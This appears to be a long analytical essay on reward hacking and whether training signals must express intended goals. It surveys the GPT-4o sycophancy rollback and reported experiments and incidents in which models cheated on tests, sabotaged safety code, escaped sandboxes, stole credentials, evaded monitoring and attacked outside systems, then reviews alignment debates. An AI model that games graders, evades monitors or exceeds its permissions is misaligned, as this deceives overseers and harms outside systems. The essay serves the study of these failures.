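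Before OpenAI released the update, its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did its *A/B tests*, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision wrong.

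The A/B tests were a weak check on this reward. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they relied on much the same judgements as the new training signal. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well on both the tests and the training signal. Hosking and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues, had already found that people approve of confident or persuasive answers that are wrong. The expert testers judged by a different standard, but their impression was the only evidence against the favourable test results.

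By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a user's message. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

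Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, so something in the update caused the change, but the case doesn't establish how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI had the access needed to find out, but it called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal.

It is also unclear whether the answers improved before they got worse, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, or got worse from the start, as in Wahi's calculation with a proxy that overrates a common output. Scores from different stages of training would distinguish the two, but OpenAI's accounts don't include any.

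### Training on tests with known flaws

Anthropic has run the kind of experiments missing from the GPT-4o case. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on the first, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers took a pretrained model, gave it hints about how to manipulate rewards, and trained it in real programming environments. An *environment* is a set of tasks together with the program that scores them. Some scoring programs are easy to fool. For instance, if a program checks only whether the submitted code reports success when it finishes, code that stops immediately and reports success will pass before any test has run.

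The model learned to exploit the tests. It also began to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded, including deception and sabotage. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage safety research code it had been given to work on.

The training instructions affected how far the misconduct spread. Prompts that strictly forbade exploits made the model more likely to sabotage and lie, because it learned the exploits anyway. When the prompt allowed the model to exploit the tests, the model continued to do so, but the behaviour spread much less to other situations.

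The scoring was the same under both kinds of prompt, so the reward for an exploit can't by itself explain a difference between them. This makes the comparison good evidence about cause, which matters for the dispute over whether a training signal must express the goal. A developer who wants working code still has to fix the tests, because even when the prompt permits the exploit, the model is rewarded for code that doesn't work.

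The researchers supplied the hints and picked environments they knew a model could exploit, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for any released model. They wanted to know whether learning to cheat on programming tests can lead to wider misconduct, and under these conditions it did.

A later Anthropic experiment came closer to a commercial training run. The researchers trained a model in the same size class as Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be exploited. They regard the result as a plausible approximation of what would happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent or detect reward hacking.

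In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its *sandbox* (the isolated system meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

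The model appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or offered no high reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotaged research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task, but they warn that this model's problems are very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. The 2025 experiment did find sabotage, but the two models were trained differently, so the reason for the difference isn't obvious.

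The comparison with the starting model shows that something in the training produced the attacks, but it can't fully separate the effect of the flaws in the environments from that of the large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Training a second copy for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor behind real incidents in 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests.

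### Cheating that distorts a measurement

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has often found reward hacking in its own tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes examples of models from several developers exploiting bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them. A simple misunderstanding of the task is therefore unlikely to explain the behavior, but these answers don't show how the models came to act this way.

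A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements unusable. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

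| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, but this may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If cheating counts as success, the estimate partly measures the model's ability to defeat METR's scoring. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the general trend, it believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals.

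In this case the intended goal was a measurement, and the test score was its proxy. The scores did not train the model, so it can't have learned to cheat from them. It must have acquired the tendency in earlier training, worked out the exploits during the test, or both. The same applies to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked.

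*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists several similar cases that other evaluators found that year. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to do this and sixteen failed ones.

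A third case is SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, and the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That figure includes the reviewer's own mistakes. Whether retrieval is a fault depends on what the test permits, since programmers at work are usually right to look for an existing solution. But if the judgement is roughly correct, most of the successes are poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

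The rate of detected cheating can become a misleading proxy. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, which gives a detected rate of 18%. After the developer trains the model against the monitor, the model cheats on 15% of tasks, but the monitor catches only 20% of those cases, so the detected rate is 3%. The detected rate has fallen by five-sixths, while actual cheating has fallen by only a quarter.

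METR has this problem in mind when it calls GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misconduct reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Training against the model's written reasoning would pressure the model to conceal its intentions, and METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to do this. One limitation of METR's report on the model is that OpenAI had to approve it before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

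### Comparing models from different developers

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of AI models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, which Gray Swan (2026) describes as exploiting weaknesses in an objective or an evaluation without completing the intended task. The rates varied widely over 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

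| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement lists three Anthropic models and two OpenAI models as the group with the lowest rates, ranging from 0.7% to 9.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't on that list, and its reported rate is higher than 0.7%, so the exact order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain.

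Small differences between models mean little with only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8% is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times. A model could therefore reach 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating once in every 25 attempts at each scenario. If one scenario accounts for most of a model's rate, replacing it could move the model several places in the ranking. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is too large for one or two unusual tasks to explain, since it's equivalent to cheating every time in almost 15 additional scenarios.

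A different test could still give different rates. METR warns that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. The choice of loopholes also affects the rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives models chances to skip a verification step, infer an answer from information near the task, or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. A model might often skip verification but never tamper, so its overall rate would depend on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark included.

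Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and follows a published policy on conflicts of interest. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Customers appear at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so favouritism towards customers in general is unlikely to explain it. Kolter's position is a more specific conflict, since an OpenAI model came first. Gray Swan lets others examine and reuse its results, which makes them easier to challenge.

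### From a rate back to a reward

A model has to notice a loophole before it can use it, and training affects both steps. The rates therefore don't support the conclusion that Google and xAI trained on worse rewards than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose two models each cheat on 4% of tasks. The first notices the loophole in 80% of tasks and uses it in 5% of the cases where it notices. The second notices it in only 5% of tasks but uses it in 80% of those cases. The two models look the same on a benchmark, but if both became good enough to notice every loophole, the first would cheat on 5% of tasks and the second on 80%. Relatedly, evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, warn that models are becoming more capable problem-solvers and may also have learned reward-hacking strategies in training.

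Even if a model did learn to cheat in training, many parts of the training could be responsible. A unit test might have had a gap, a reward model might have overrated confident claims of success, or a grader might have given credit for missing steps. The cause could also be text the model was trained on, rather than a reward. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in which training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, could make a model hack rewards more or less often.

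A low rate is just as hard to interpret. The developer may have used rewards with few flaws, trained on flawed rewards and then added separate training against cheating, or trained on scenarios like those in the benchmark.

To trace a rate to a particular reward, an investigator would need to know which signals and environments the developer used, how it weighted them, and how the model behaved at different stages of training. The best test would be to retrain from the same starting point with one component removed. Developers keep most of this information private, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusual because it names a specific signal, but it omits how OpenAI weighted the signals.

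The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports, however, that OpenAI restricted METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week of the agents' activity and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

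In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

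Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing with its task. The company searched its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series, but did not find a definitive root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning less common on a separate test.

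These findings are compatible with the experiment on 80 flawed environments. That experiment showed that training on exploitable tests can lead a model to attack outside systems, while the search of the training data was meant to find out whether something similar had happened to Mythos 5. Comparisons with newer models also give only limited help in finding the cause, because successive production models differ in many ways at once. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that updated training environments explain the reduction in biased reasoning.

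## The dispute over whether the training signal must express the goal

Alignment researchers disagree about whether models come to pursue whatever their reward measures. If models do, the training signal has to express the intended goal very accurately, and investigators could more easily trace a model's misconduct back to a reward. If models don't, an inaccurate signal might still produce a well-behaved system, and an accurate one might not.

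### Outer and inner alignment

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people have optimised a thing to do from what the thing itself optimises for. People have optimised bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do this. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for parameters with a low loss. The network it produces may also be one, for instance if it compares possible moves and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

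Such a network has its own objective, which no programmer wrote, so alignment has two parts. *Outer alignment* means matching the training objective to the intended goal, and *inner alignment* means matching the network's own objective to the training objective.

Inner alignment can fail even when the reward matches what the developers want. For example, developers who want an agent to reach doors might give it a reward of 1 for reaching one, but train it only in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze, so the reward can't favour one goal over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may head competently for the red objects.

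The four combinations are easier to compare in a case where a developer wants working code and rewards a model for passing tests:

| Training signal | What the model pursues | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tests | Passing the tests | Working code |
| Complete tests | Code that resembles its training examples | Faulty code on unfamiliar tasks |
| Tests with gaps | Passing the tests | Code that exploits the gaps |
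| Tests with gaps | Code that does what the user meant | Working code |

In the last row, outer and inner alignment both fail, yet the developer gets what they wanted. The dispute is largely about whether training can reliably produce such cases.

### Turner's objection

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a training signal can often produce the intended goal without expressing it. He criticizes the strategy of writing an objective that captures what people want, training a system on it, and getting the system to pursue only that objective.

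Turner starts from how a loss or reward changes a network. In the score-function gradient, the reward is only a number that multiplies ∇log π(y). No term in the update encodes what the reward was meant to represent, and the network never receives the reward function itself. Turner points out that someone could erase the reward code after every update and restore it before the next one without changing the result. He compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Similarly, a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws.

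If a system does pursue high evaluations, those evaluations must be right about every plan it can think of, a requirement Turner calls *robust grading*. He is 95% confident that any grader used this way would give high scores to some plans for reasons unrelated to the goal. There are enormously many possible plans, and a very capable system would be looking for the ones that are wrongly scored high. Researchers have failed to write a robust grader even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and then stopping.

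A grader is also a physical machine, so a system could raise its score by altering the machine's output. Penalties for tampering may not prevent this. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step, while tampering incurs a one-time penalty of 1,000 points and then earns 100 per step. Tampering gives the higher total score from the eleventh step onwards.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable. Developers usually conclude that they need better proxies, whereas Turner concludes that they should avoid building systems that pursue evaluations at all.

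Turner's evidence for an alternative comes from people. Human brains have reward circuits that respond to things like sugar and pain, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the output of those circuits. Past rewards helped him come to value his friends. Pursuing reward itself can be disastrous. Turner cites a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an electrode fitted for chronic pain, and who found it so pleasurable that for two years she neglected her family and often her own hygiene. He argues that human values, the only ones known to be compatible with human interests, arose through what would standardly count as a failure of inner alignment.

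Turner guesses that this is about one bit of evidence against the outer–inner approach, enough to double the odds against it. That seems reasonable for an argument based on a single species whose brains differ from neural networks in many ways.

A signal can therefore be inaccurate and still produce good behaviour. In one of Turner's examples, a trainer watches an agent through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. The agent could fool the trainer by putting a realistic video screen in the window, but it has no reason to if training has made it care about gold coins. Turner also doubts that all of a system's values have to match people's if it cares about people enough for this to affect its decisions.

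He doesn't claim that any reward will do. All else being equal, he would still reward good actions and penalise bad ones, and for chess he would reward winning, because a program can check exactly who has won.

### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner thinks imprecise use of the word "loss" makes the subject more confusing, and distinguishes four meanings. With unit tests as the example, they are:

- *Physical loss*: the computation that runs during training, such as a test program on a server.
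- *Mathematical loss*: the idealised function, which might assign 0 to every program that passes and 1 to every program that fails.
- *Loss as a representation*: the claim that this function expresses a goal, such as writing useful code.
- *Loss as a motive*: a system's own desire to achieve a low loss.

He would keep the physical and mathematical meanings. He thinks talk of motives needs more detail, because a system that wants a low number in the computer's memory might overwrite that number, while one that wants to make accurate predictions would not. He would have developers describe how they want the system to think and why a particular loss would make it think that way, rather than say that the loss represents a goal.

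Hubinger has moved in the same direction. He now describes training using a *training goal*, the kind of model a developer hopes to get, and a *training rationale*, the reasons to expect that training will produce it. Turner quotes him as saying that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume one route to an aligned model, in which developers find an aligned loss and then find a model that optimises for it.

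The idea of a loss that represents a goal can have a definite meaning, though. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as human brains do, defines outer misalignment in *Reward Function Design* (2025) as rewarding behaviour contrary to what the programmer wanted, or penalising behaviour the programmer wanted. By this definition, a test that accepts broken code is misaligned whatever goal the model pursues. Developers can look for such errors without knowing the model's motives, so they would lose a useful concept if they followed Turner's advice completely.

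### What a flawed signal reinforces

One reply to Turner is that, by his own account, errors in the signal matter. If a program that stops early and reports success receives the full reward, the update makes such programs more likely. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find these errors, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold reward fell as optimisation continued.

Hubinger's position is close to this. Turner wrote an imagined conversation between them, which Hubinger approved as a fair account of his views. In it, Hubinger accepts that the trainer behind the glass doesn't strictly need to be impossible to fool. In practice, he expects developers to need more reward data to rule out an agent that also likes silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception. Both men therefore think the rewards affect what a system learns, and they disagree more about how much protection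 against trickery the signal needs.

Turner answers partly that an extremely capable system could secretly stop its own parameters from changing, after which rewards would do nothing. He would concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, when people can supervise a system more easily. This works only if good values formed early survive the rest of training. The falls in gold reward show that late training has still changed behaviour in language models so far, although those experiments measured outputs, not values.

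A commenter on Turner's essay agrees with the chisel comparison but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. If the loss doesn't determine what the finished system pursues, developers have even less control over the result, and even a perfect signal might produce bizarre values. Turner accepts much of this. He thinks the central unsolved problem is predicting how a system will generalise, and he doubts that anyone will have a precise theory in time. But he adds that an inner-aligned system would also need a very particular internal structure, and nobody has described how to produce one.

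So both routes depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, and this doesn't show that Turner's is easier. But he said he would become more pessimistic if, within about a year, he had no experimentally confirmed insights that depended on thinking of loss as a chisel.

### Byrnes on designing rewards

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning, he says, probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can greatly change what a program learns. A game-playing program that receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing learns to win, but it learns to lose if the two numbers are swapped.

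He is mainly concerned with future agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. He considers these much harder to align than current language models, but thinks his argument would also apply to language models that got most of their abilities this way.

His main example is a penalty for lying. Because the penalty applies only to lies that someone detects, it is really a penalty for getting caught. Suppose a successful lie earns 1 point and a detected one costs 10. If the chance of detection is p, the average reward for lying is

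(1 − p) · 1 − p · 10 = 1 − 11p

Lying raises the agent's expected score whenever p is below about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to about 1%, but a lie that is certain to escape notice still earns 1 point. An agent that can identify which lies will go unnoticed would learn to tell them.

Byrnes calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and he thinks such rewards will eventually lead agents to scheme. He thinks part of the human reward system works differently. Most people feel bad at the thought of a friend suffering far away, even if nobody would ever know they had caused it. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise suffering when other people are present, then uses this to generate rewards from thoughts about absent people. An artificial version would have to read the agent's internal states. The distinction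 between inner and outer alignment would then be less useful, since it assumes that the reward is based on behaviour.

Byrnes and Turner draw different lessons from similar facts about people. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though their brains would reward them for taking it, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Turner sees this independence from reward as the way good values can arise. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that they programmed the reward function, in which case an agent that edits its own rewards would be a serious problem.

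But Byrnes doesn't think the reward has to describe the goal either. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from a reward function that deals with things like pain and hunger. He also warns that fitting an agent's desires too closely to its reward leads it to exploit errors in the reward, and that stopping the fitting early creates other problems. He and Turner therefore disagree less about whether a signal must express the goal than about how much depends on choosing the right signal.

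One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubts that the right reward function exists. The commenter argues that heavily optimising any single number tends to push a capable agent towards extreme solutions, so developers would also need suitable pretraining, constraints and tools for inspecting the agent. The agent could instead infer what people want from their behaviour. Byrnes is sceptical of this too, partly because developers would first have to identify which of the agent's internal variables stand for a person or for human values, a difficulty that also arises in the pointers problem.

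### Language models as a source of the signal

Matthew Barnett thinks language models have already made one part of the problem much easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he discusses a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI, in which someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true in a way that hurts her. It left out her health and everything else the person cared about.

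Barnett argues that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones in such cases nearly as well as an average person. It gave its judgements on request, rather than merely understanding human values internally. Developers could therefore ask a later model how good an outcome is and use the answer as the value function that MIRI had expected to be hard to write. He doesn't claim that this makes any system care about the answer.

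Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a highly capable AI to have trouble predicting people's judgements. He thinks the difficulty is getting complex values into the system's preferences, which a good predictive model of those values doesn't do. Another critic said that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could follow every step of another model's reasoning.

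To supply a training signal, the judge only has to give the right answers, whether or not it cares about them. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the system that learns from those answers. Barnett's proposal therefore addresses outer alignment and leaves inner alignment open.

Even as a contribution to outer alignment, the proposal depends on whether the judge stays reliable when a model is trained to satisfy it, which reliability in conversation doesn't guarantee. Barnett's standard is the judgement of an ordinary person. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies learned to exploit language-model graders, though they exploited a stronger grader less.

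Better judges may not be enough once systems outperform them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". That assessment predates the 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside systems. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Hubinger considers overseeing systems smarter than people the crucial problem. It also quotes Jan Leike, who helped propose recursive reward modelling, as saying that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

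### The same reward with different instructions

Anthropic's 2025 experiment partly tests these positions. With the same scoring, misconduct spread further when the training prompts forbade exploits than when they permitted them.

Turner's account explains this well. An update strengthens whatever led to the rewarded act, which can include a willingness to defy instructions if the act was prohibited, or to follow them if it was permitted. Turner had described a similar effect with a penalty, using the example of an AI that leaves its laboratory without permission because it wrongly believes someone outside is dying. Penalising it for leaving could make it less willing to help people.

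The result can also support the view that the training signal should express the goal. Training rewarded exploits whether the prompt forbade or permitted them, but the misconduct spread further when the prompt forbade them and so conflicted with the reward.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving a model different reasons for the same forbidden exploit. If its behaviour elsewhere depended on the reason given, the conflict between instructions and reward couldn't be the whole explanation.

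The evidence is mixed for the commenter who expects developers to have less control. The prohibition backfired, which would have been hard to predict from the reward. But changing the wording reduced the damage, so developers have some control that doesn't come from the reward.

The positions differ more clearly in what they predict for future systems:

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
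|---|---|---|
| The signal must express the goal | More capable systems increasingly pursue the flaws in their training signal | Systems that recognise these flaws but still do what was intended after long training |
| Turner | The same rewards can lead to different values, depending on why the system acted | General behaviour that follows the reward whatever the instructions or earlier training |
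| Developers have less control | Nobody can reliably forecast a system's values from how it was trained | Repeated correct forecasts for new training methods |
| Byrnes | Agents rewarded only for visible behaviour learn to misbehave when they expect to escape detection | Highly capable agents of this kind that behave equally well when they believe nobody can catch them |
| Barnett | Language models can judge outcomes about as well as people, including when developers train on their answers | Policies that keep learning to exploit these judges, even as the judges improve |

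The 2025 experiment doesn't test Barnett's claim, since programs supplied the rewards. It is also a weak test of Byrnes's claim. The model had learned from a vast amount of human text before any reinforcement learning, so it may have already had the concepts needed to understand the prompts, such as permission and cheating. An agent that learned mostly from rewards might lack these concepts, so the same change of wording might have no effect.
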